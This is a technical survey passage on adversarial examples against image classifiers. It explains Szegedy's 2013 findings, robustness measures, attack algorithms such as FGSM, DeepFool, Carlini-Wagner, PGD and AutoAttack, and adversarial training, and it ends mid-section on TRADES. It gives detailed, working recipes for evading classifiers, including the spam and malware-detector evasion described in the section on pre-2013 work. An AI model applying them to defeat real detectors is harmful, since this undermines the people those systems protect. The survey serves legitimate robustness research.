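# Adversarial examples since 2013: worst-case attacks and defences, and the case for probabilistic and distributional measures of robustness

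## The 2013 discovery and the basic terms

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly, usually on purpose, in a way that makes a machine-learning model get it wrong while a person would still read it correctly. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph. For example, a model labels a picture of a school bus correctly but labels a nearly identical copy "ostrich". Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google, New York University and elsewhere introduced the term in December 2013 in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. A large literature on attacks and defences followed.

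Most of that literature judges a model by its worst case. If any change within some small range of an image causes an error, the model counts as failing on that image, however rare such changes are. A smaller body of work measures how often a random change causes an error, or how much performance drops when the whole population of inputs shifts. A model can do badly on one of these measures and well on another, as numbers in the 2013 paper already showed.

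### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. The image is represented as a list of numbers $x$, one per pixel for a grey image, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. A neural network computes the function in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple non-linear step to them, and the last layer produces one score per label. The network returns the label with the highest score.

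The weights in those sums, written together as $\theta$, come from training. Developers choose a loss function $J(\theta, x, y)$, which is small when the true label $y$ scores high relative to the other labels and large when it scores low. They adjust the weights to lower the average loss over a set of labelled training images. To do this they use the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. Back-propagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers.

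The same algorithm also works when the weights are fixed and the pixels vary. The gradient then gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. Anyone who has the weights can follow the gradient, altering an image step by step until the predicted label changes.

Developers test a finished classifier on images kept out of training. Its clean accuracy is the share of these unaltered images that it labels correctly. This test assumes that future inputs will come from the same source as the test images, an assumption that fails when somebody picks inputs to cause errors.

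### The experiment of Szegedy and colleagues

Szegedy and colleagues set out to check a belief about smoothness. Researchers had generally supposed that if a network classifies an image correctly, it will also classify correctly everything within a small enough radius of that image, since tiny changes to pixels do not turn one object into another. Earlier tests had mostly relied on random variations. Szegedy and colleagues searched for exceptions instead. For an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values and a chosen wrong label $l$, they posed the problem

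$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m .$$

Here $r$ is the change to the image and $\lVert r \rVert_2$ is its straight-line length. The last condition keeps every pixel within its valid range.

This problem is awkward to solve directly, because the label jumps from one value to another and gives a gradient method nothing to follow. They therefore replaced the condition on the label with a penalty, and minimised

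$$c\,\lVert r \rVert + J(\theta, x+r, l)$$

within the same pixel limits. The constant $c$ sets the price of a large change against the benefit of a low loss on the wrong label. For each value of $c$ they ran L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves, and they searched over $c$ for the smallest change that still produced the label $l$. With a convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl) this would find the true minimum. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the method finds a small change without proving that no smaller one exists.

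They tried it on three kinds of data. They trained several small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels. For ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, they used AlexNet, which had made deep learning prominent in computer vision a year earlier. They also used a network with about a billion parameters that other researchers had trained without labels on some 10 million YouTube images. In every network, for every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye.

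They measured the size of a change by its root-mean-square value per pixel, which they called distortion. On AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale. On MNIST, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units misread 1.64% of clean test digits, but its accuracy fell to zero at an average distortion of 0.058. A simpler linear classifier, trained with a heavy penalty on large weights, required an average distortion of 0.14, but it also misread a fifth of the clean digits.

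Adversarial examples made for one network also caused errors in others, an effect known as transfer. To test whether this depended on a shared training set, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Changes crafted against one network caused errors on 5.9% of digits in the other, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the crafted changes to a distortion of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. The directions of change therefore transferred well across training sets, although the smallest change that worked on one network was often too small to work on another. Later experiments on what networks learn tried to explain why.

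The paper also includes an early defence. The group trained a small MNIST network while continually mixing new adversarial examples into its training data. Its error on clean test digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a similar network trained with a weight penalty alone. This gain in clean accuracy does not show how well the network would have resisted a new attack.

### Crafted changes against random noise

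The comparison with Gaussian noise matters most for the later argument about measures. This noise changes each pixel by an independent random amount, drawn from a bell curve whose standard deviation sets the typical size of the change. The MNIST network with two layers of 100 units had the following errors.

| Change to the digits | Distortion | Share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Crafted against this network | 0.058 | 100% |
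| Crafted against a network with two layers of 200 units | 0.065 | 20.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 0% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.3 | 5% |

Noise five times as large as the crafted change thus caused one-twentieth as many errors. Szegedy and colleagues also increased the noise to a standard deviation of 1. People can hardly read the digits at that level, but about half were still labelled correctly.

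Szegedy et al. guessed that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" of the input space. These pockets would be so thin that random sampling almost never lands in one, yet so numerous that one lies close to nearly every image, much as rational numbers lie close to every point on a line. The researchers did not measure how much of the space the pockets fill, and they left open how often such inputs occur.

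The low error rate under noise supports pockets less than it seems to, because a single flat boundary between the right label and the wrong one could also produce it. A distortion of 0.058 over 784 pixels is a straight-line distance of about 1.6 (0.058 times the square root of 784). Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 moves the image by only about 0.1 in the direction of the boundary, because nearly all of the movement is in other directions. The boundary is then 16 standard deviations away, so noise would almost never reach it, even though every point beyond it is an error. However, a flat boundary is too simple a model to explain the results at a noise level of 0.3, where it predicts roughly one error in 30 million and the table shows 5%. Some of the discrepancy probably comes from averaging over digits, some of which are much nearer to a boundary than others.

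### Evasion attacks before 2013

Computer security researchers had studied attacks on learning systems before 2013. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces this work to spam filters in 2004 and calls it a misconception that it began with deep networks. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game in which the spammer incurs a penalty for each change to a message. The spammer looks for the altered message with the lowest total penalty that the filter accepts. Szegedy and colleagues posed the same problem with pixel distances in place of word penalties. On a collection with 481 spam messages, an ordinary filter missed 94 before the attack and all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 words. A filter that knew the spammer's exact strategy missed 93. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) got half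 of the blocked spam past two common types of filter by adding 150 words or fewer, and by adding only 30 when they could send the filter test messages.

These filters were linear, meaning they added up evidence word by word. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) extended the attack to non-linear models by following gradients. Adding 5 to 10 keywords to a malicious PDF file was almost always enough to evade a linear detector. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade because the gradient was close to zero over wide regions, where the search stalled. Adding a term that drew the search towards files resembling legitimate ones got it moving again. The networks had seemed robust largely because the attack was weak, and researchers would misjudge later defences many times for the same reason.

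Szegedy and colleagues added a focus on the size of the change. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples* that earlier attackers might rewrite every character of an email, whereas the newer work looks for the smallest change that causes an error.

### Norms, budgets and threat models

Szegedy and colleagues fixed the error they wanted and minimised the change. Most later work turns this around, as Biggio and colleagues had done: it fixes the largest change an attacker may make and looks for the most harmful one within that limit. The limit is the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$. It means nothing until one also states a norm, the rule for measuring size. Three are common:

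- The $\ell_0$ measure counts the pixels that differ, whatever the amount.
- The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes.
- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. A budget of 0.1 lets an attacker move every pixel by up to 0.1.

The same number allows very different attacks under different norms. On an MNIST digit, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 permits an $\ell_2$ change of up to 2.8, well beyond the distance of 1.6 that was enough to fool the network above. Norms also only roughly match human perception. A digit shifted one pixel to the side stays legible, but pixels along its edges may go from nearly black to nearly white, which is a very large $\ell_\infty$ change.

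A budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, may change and wants. Biggio and Roli classify goals by whether the attacker wants one particular wrong label or any wrong label, and whether the attack is aimed at a few chosen inputs or all of them. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's weights. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs, or builds the attack on a substitute model and relies on it transferring to the target. Biggio and Roli note that even a black-box attacker can infer from the task roughly what the training data looked like and, for images, that the inputs are pixels.

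Given a threat model, robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. The definition must include the attack because an attack can miss a harmful change that exists. Reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the model's true worst-case accuracy, and a better attack may lower it.

### Three questions about the same model

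Take an image $x$ with true label $y$ and a budget $\epsilon$. The pointwise question is whether a bad point exists nearby:

$$\text{Is there a } \delta \text{ with } \lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon \text{ and } f(x+\delta) \ne y\,?$$

For each image, either some allowed change makes the model misclassify it or none does. A successful attack proves that such a change exists, but only a certificate, a mathematical proof that covers every allowed change, can prove that none does.

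The probabilistic question is how likely a random change is to hit a bad point. It needs a distribution $\omega$ from which to draw the change:

$$\Pr_{\delta \sim \omega}\big[\, f(x+\delta) \ne y \,\big].$$

Probabilistic robustness is one minus this number. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) credits the approach to a 2018 paper by Webb and colleagues. When every change within the budget is equally likely, the probability of failure is the proportion of the surrounding region that is adversarial, which is how *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) defines it. The definition in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) instead lets $\omega$ differ from one image to the next, provided it never exceeds the budget. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) turns the probability back into a yes-or-no test by setting a tolerance $\kappa$ and checking whether the failure rate stays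 below it.

If no bad point exists within the budget, the failure probability is zero for every such $\omega$. The reverse does not hold. The MNIST noise results suggest that a network can have a bad point close to every digit and still make no errors in a large random sample. Whether a low failure probability is reassuring depends on where the changes come from. *PRBench* (2025) argues that many applications only need the risk to stay under an acceptable threshold. That seems right for sensor noise or dust on a lens, if $\omega$ resembles the real disturbance. But an attacker with access to gradients can search for a bad point directly, and can find one in seconds that random sampling would miss for years.

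The distributional question concerns the whole population of inputs, $P$, instead of one image at a time. It asks how high the average loss can climb if $P$ shifts to some other distribution $Q$ within a distance $\rho$:

$$\sup_{Q \,:\, W(P,Q) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}\big[\, J(\theta, x, y) \,\big].$$

A common choice for $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Because the limit applies to the average, an adversary can move some images further than others. With $\rho = 0.1$, it could leave nine images in ten unchanged and move the tenth by a full unit, which a limit of 0.1 on each image would forbid. If the limit does apply to each image separately, the adversary's best strategy is again to search for the worst point near every input.

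## Attack algorithms that search for the worst nearby input

The L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues was slow. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that it took more than 50 seconds per image on a network for small colour photographs, so attacking a test set of 10,000 images would take nearly six days. Later algorithms still followed the gradient, but changed the loss, the steps or the stopping rule to save time or to find errors that earlier attacks had missed.

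### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from a linear model, which scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixels, $w \cdot x$. A change $\delta$ moves the score by $w \cdot \delta$. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the score and may move each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. Every pixel contributes its own term to the sum, so the best plan is to move each one by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign:

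$$\delta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad w \cdot \delta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n .$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. With more pixels, the change still has $\ell_\infty$ size $\epsilon$, but its effect on the score grows in proportion to $n$.

Take a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, the number in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Every weight has size $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.018, and some are negative. The classifier answers "cat" when the score is above zero and "dog" when it is below. It gives a certain photograph of a cat a score of 0.5, so the margin is 0.5. The attacker may change each pixel value by 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual brightness scale. Moving one value that far lowers the score by less than 0.0006. Moving all of them, each against the sign of its weight, lowers it by

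$$\frac{8}{255} \times 3072 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{3072}} = \frac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74 .$$

If no pixel hits the end of its valid range, the score falls to about −1.24 and the answer flips to "dog". The attack doesn't need the whole budget, because a change of 0.009 per pixel, a little over two brightness steps, brings the score to zero. Random noise of the same size per pixel would almost never flip this answer.

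A neural network is not linear, but its loss is roughly linear close to any given image:

$$J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y).$$

The gradient now plays the part of the weights, and the same reasoning gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\delta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attack computes the gradient with one pass of back-propagation and then takes a single step. It needs so little computation that researchers could generate new adversarial examples throughout training. On MNIST with a budget of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network, which is piecewise linear, to 89.4%. A budget of 0.25 is large, but people can still read the digits.

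### The linear explanation and the objections to it

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that extreme non-linearity creates pockets of error. Designers choose components that behave linearly over wide ranges because they make networks easier to train. In high dimensions, many tiny changes can add up to a large one, as in the cat example. This account explains why plain linear classifiers also have adversarial examples, and why such a crude attack works on deep networks. It also explains why noise is a poor substitute for attacks in training, since random changes mostly cancel out. When the group trained maxout networks on digits with random noise of the same size, the networks still misread 86% to 90% of FGSM digits, about as many as a network trained without noise.

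Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the argument leaves out how the score itself changes with image size. The attacker's effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, but the score grows too, so the ratio can stay the same. They trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, first at 28 by 28 pixels and then on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200. The straight-line distance needed to get 99% of the digits misclassified rose from 4.6 to 31. Since the larger images had 51 times as many pixels, the change per pixel was about the same, and the larger images were no easier to attack.

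They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and the class would then be unclear to a person too.

Both cases fit the formula $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, but they contradict the claim that a large number of inputs is enough. An attack on a linear model succeeds when this quantity exceeds the margin. The cat example assumed a margin of 0.5; with a score of 5, a shift of 1.74 would not have changed the classification. Tanay and Griffin proposed a different reason for small margins. Real images fill only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values. Training can tilt the boundary in directions along which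 the images hardly vary, with almost no loss of accuracy, until it passes very close to them.

Another objection is that deep networks may not be linear over the distances that matter. Many networks are exactly linear only within each of many small regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, computed where a straight line from an image to its FGSM version crosses from one region to the next. If the linear explanation held literally, the whole line would lie in one region, but it crossed many, usually more than a line in a random direction did. The gradient at the image differed from the gradients along the line by more than 250% on average.

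That seems to conflict with a measurement by Carlini and Wagner (2016) in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 images to an adversarial example and found that the score of the wrong label rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both results can be right, because the score may climb steadily along one line while the gradient changes a lot in the thousands of other directions.

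The evidence on robust networks is harder to reconcile with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear". Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear pieces around images in networks trained to resist attacks. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) describes a training penalty that makes networks more linear near each image, and the resulting networks were among the most robust of their time. A linear function with small weights barely responds to a small change in its input, so the vulnerability seems to come from steep slopes, whether or not the function is linear.

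Theorists have since proved a version of the original claim. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) showed that one step along the gradient is enough to flip the output of such a network. The step is shorter than the input by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends this to networks with more layers. These proofs cover random weights, which training changes. The linear picture explains well why gradient attacks succeed so often, but it does not predict which trained networks will be hard to attack.

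### DeepFool

FGSM takes a single step that moves every pixel by the full budget, even when a much smaller change would cause an error. It therefore gives a poor estimate of how far an image is from the nearest misclassified input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed DeepFool to estimate that distance.

For a linear classifier with two labels and score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the boundary is a flat surface. The shortest route to it is a perpendicular line:

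$$r = -\frac{s(x)}{\lVert w \rVert_2^2}\, w, \qquad \lVert r \rVert_2 = \frac{|s(x)|}{\lVert w \rVert_2} .$$

The weight vector in the cat example has a length of 1, so the boundary is 0.5 away. The FGSM change had a length of 1.74.

With several labels, write $z_k(x)$ for the network's score for label $k$ and $\hat{y}$ for the label it currently predicts. DeepFool then repeats these steps:

1. For every other label $k$, compute the gap in scores $g_k = z_k(x) - z_{\hat{y}}(x)$ and its gradient $v_k$.
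2. Treat each boundary as flat, which puts it at a distance of $|g_k| / \lVert v_k \rVert_2$, and pick the label $l$ with the nearest one.
3. Move the image by $\dfrac{|g_l|}{\lVert v_l \rVert_2^2}\, v_l$.
4. Stop if the predicted label has changed. Otherwise compute new gradients at the new point and continue.

The group multiplied the final change by 1.02 to push the image just over the boundary. For $\ell_\infty$ changes, the procedure divides by the sum of the gradient's absolute values and moves each pixel in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.

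On the network that had taken L-BFGS over 50 seconds per image, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds and found slightly smaller changes. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, its average change was 0.19% of the length of the image, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. Some of that gap comes from the set-up. The experiment used one FGSM budget for all images, the smallest that fooled 90% of them, so easy images received much more change than they needed. It also measured straight-line length, which FGSM does not minimise. DeepFool is greedy, so it may not find the smallest change that fools the network.

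### The Carlini-Wagner attack

DeepFool cannot aim for a particular wrong label, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) points out. L-BFGS can, but it depends on a loss that sometimes gives it nothing to follow. That loss was usually cross-entropy. A network first turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the true label's probability:

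$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y .$$

When one score is far above the rest, its probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

Carlini and Wagner kept the overall form that Szegedy and colleagues had used, a penalty on size plus a term for the label, and replaced the label term. For a target label $t$, they minimised

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big( \max_{i \ne t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa \Big).$$

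The second term uses the raw scores, before softmax. With $\kappa = 0$, it measures how far the target label's score is below the highest score, and it is zero once the target's score matches the highest. From then on, the optimiser only has to shrink the change. A larger $\kappa$ makes the optimiser continue until the target's score exceeds every other score by $\kappa$, which produces adversarial examples that transfer better to other models.

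They compared seven candidate losses for this role on MNIST. With randomly chosen targets, the cross-entropy loss always succeeded but needed changes about a quarter larger than the best loss did. Three losses based on probabilities failed on roughly half of the targets. The weaker losses make it hard to balance the two terms. For cross-entropy, the average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example. A value of $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large near the adversarial example, where the size of the change then has almost no effect on the search.

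Pixel limits caused another problem. Clipping pixels to the valid range after each step disturbs optimisers that carry information over from earlier steps. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote the altered image as

$$x + \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(u) + 1\big)$$

and searched over $u$, which can take any value. The right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1. When comparing losses, they ran up to 10,000 steps for each value of $c$ and used 20 rounds of binary search to find the smallest value that worked. At the end they rounded every pixel to one of the 256 levels that an image file can store, since the changes were small enough for rounding to undo them.

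On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs with ten labels, the new attack reached the easiest wrong label with an average change of length 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. On ImageNet, it reached a random target label for every image, while FGSM did so for 2%. Its $\ell_\infty$ version could give an ImageNet photograph any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. The new attack also succeeded every time on networks with defensive distillation, which had stopped earlier attacks by hiding the gradient. The $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ versions were typically 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier attacks.

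### Projected gradient descent

A benchmark usually fixes the budget and asks whether an error exists within it, so a slow search for the shortest change does more work than necessary. FGSM answers the right question quickly, but its one long step follows a gradient that may no longer point uphill at the far end. Kurakin and colleagues therefore split the step into many small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added random starting points and made the result, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack:

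$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big( x^{(k)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\big) \Big).$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the nearest allowed point. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, this means clipping each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value and to the valid range. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) describes the attack for an $\ell_2$ budget, which replaces the sign of the gradient with the gradient divided by its length. A limit on Wasserstein distance turns PGD into an attack on a whole data distribution.

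The loss may have many separate peaks within the budget, and a single run climbs only one. PGD therefore starts from a random point inside the allowed region. The attacker can restart it many times and keep any run that causes an error. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each one. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but similar in height, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks than PGD does.

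Their CIFAR-10 model, trained against PGD, labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly. With a budget of 8 brightness levels, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

The conjecture has only partly held up. Local maxima with similar loss can lie on different sides of a decision boundary, so restarts still matter. On the group's own MNIST model, going from one start to 20 cut accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3%. Changing how the attack takes steps can also help. Frank-Wolfe methods avoid projection by always moving part of the way towards a point inside the allowed region. In *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025), the simplest of these methods lowered accuracy more than PGD did on all three types of model and both datasets tested.

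### AutoAttack

PGD works well when it is tuned for each model, but researchers testing their own defences often did not tune it and had little reason to. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to remove the need for tuning. They attributed PGD's failures to the cross-entropy loss and to a fixed step size, which does not depend on how many steps remain or whether the loss is still rising.

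Auto-PGD, a replacement for PGD, starts with a step of $2\epsilon$, large enough to cross the whole allowed region. It uses momentum, so each move partly continues the last one. It checks its progress after 22%, 41% and 57% of the steps, and then at ever shorter intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the moves since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not cut at that check. After each cut, it returns to the best point found so far. The search therefore explores widely at first and later refines one place, and the user chooses only the total number of steps. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six hand-set versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models.

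A better step size does not help if the gradient is zero. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 leaves every answer the same, but it pushes the top probability so close to 1 that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. The Carlini-Wagner loss avoids softmax but still grows and shrinks with the scores. Croce and Hein wanted a loss that depends only on the relative positions of the scores. They divided one gap by another to get the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, "logits" being the usual name for the raw scores:

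$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}} .$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ is the highest score and $z_{\pi_3}$ is the third highest. If the true label scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 4, the loss is $-2/6$, or about −0.33. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000, or adding 50 to each, gives the same value. The loss is positive only when the model is wrong. A targeted version aims at a label $t$:

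$$-\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2} .$$

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels.
- FAB, a descendant of DeepFool that looks for the smallest harmful change, aimed at the same number of wrong labels. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes how it can restart from random points at half the distance of its best result so far.
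- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and may query the model 5,000 times.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The figures below, from Croce and Hein, show why they combined such different methods. Each figure is the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that a network still labelled correctly under attack, with a budget of about 8/255. Mądry and colleagues trained one of the four networks, and groups led by Atzmon, Xiao and Pang trained the others.

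| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Atzmon's group | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Xiao's group | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Pang's group | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |

An evaluator who ran only the cross-entropy attack on the network from Pang's group would have reported 89.5% robust accuracy, although the network had none. FAB found no errors on the network from Xiao's group, while Square Attack caused errors on most images. The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable of the four. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack, while the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind.

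AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 published models, and the gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of the models. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack, but it became the default. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) calls it the de facto standard and also studies rounding errors in gradients, which can still make a model look more robust than it is. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (October 2026) still used FGSM, Carlini-Wagner, PGD, AutoAttack and universal perturbations for testing.

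### Attacks by query, and one change for all images

Square Attack is a black-box method. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels, queries the model for its new scores, and keeps the change if the scores move closer to an error. On the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, it unexpectedly found more errors than Auto-PGD, a white-box attack. Accuracy was 88.6% under Square Attack and 90.6% under Auto-PGD. The model's gradients apparently lead away from some of its errors.

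A universal perturbation is a single change that makes a model err on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built one by going through a set of training images one by one. Whenever the current perturbation failed to change an image's label, they used DeepFool to find the smallest addition that would, added it, and projected the total back within a size limit. With a limit of 10 brightness steps, the finished perturbation changed the label that the VGG-F network gave to 93.7% of 50,000 new ImageNet photographs. An attacker can prepare such a perturbation without knowing which photographs the model will see.

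### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

A successful attack proves that an error exists, and anyone can check it by running the model on the altered image. A failed attack proves nothing, since the search may have stopped on a low peak, followed a gradient that had rounded to zero, or run out of steps. Hence, for any collection of attacks,

$$\text{true worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under all the attacks} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under any one of them}.$$

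The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. The released version had an accuracy of 44.0% under AutoAttack, and its true accuracy on the worst nearby inputs may be lower still.

An attack's bound on robust accuracy can be loose even if running the attack for longer barely changes it. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports an example. Raising the number of PGD steps to 100 lowered a CIFAR-10 model's measured accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, because the extra steps mostly led to the same local maxima of the loss. An outside tester then combined 100 steps with 1,000 random restarts and got 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 images. AutoAttack later gave 54.9% for the model on the full test set.

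Upper bounds on robust accuracy can also rank models in the wrong order, because one bound may be much looser than another. The original papers reported robust accuracy of 66.9% for a model by Wang and Zhang and 47.0% for the one by Mądry and colleagues. AutoAttack lowered these figures to 26.9% and 44.0%, which reversed the order. A stronger attack could lower either figure further and change the order again.

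A certificate gives a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. For one MNIST model with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, the certificate guarantees at least 93.32% accuracy, and Croce and Hein measured 93.96%, so only 64 of the 10,000 test digits remain undecided. The paper that introduced the model had reported 96.38% using its own attack, which therefore missed errors on at least 242 digits.

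## Benchmark trials of adversarial training

Adversarial training runs an attack while a network is still learning, rather than after it is finished, and trains the network on the altered images. Szegedy and colleagues tried this on a small scale in 2013. In 2017 Mądry's group gave the method the form most later work has used, and since 2020 a public benchmark has compared the results.

### The min-max objective

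Ordinary training lowers the average loss on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner problem and the developer solves the outer one. If the developer could bring this average close to zero, almost no image would have a harmful change within the budget. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD stands in for it. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 brightness levels, one training step went like this:

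1. Take a batch of labelled images and move each one to a random point within the budget.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run 7 steps of PGD, each changing every pixel by 2 levels.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and their original labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, then discard the altered images.

The next time the same image comes up, the attack starts from a new random point and faces a slightly different network.

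It is not obvious that step 3 should work, because the worst change varies with the weights. By Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, the gradient at the worst point gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the point is the true maximum. Neither condition holds here, but the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

A weak attack is a bigger problem, since the network may learn to resist only that attack. When the group trained networks with FGSM at large budgets, the networks fitted the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. Network size also mattered, as some small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task from clean images.

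The CIFAR-10 network had layers ten times wider than usual. It labelled 95.2% of clean test images correctly after normal training and 87.3% after training against PGD. A white-box attacker could lower the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 45.8%, but an attacker who had to use a separately trained copy could lower it only to 64.2%.

### TRADES: separating accuracy from stability

The min-max objective uses one number for two faults: giving the wrong answer, and changing the answer when the image changes slightly. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated them. The error rate under attack is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong anyway, plus the share that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary:

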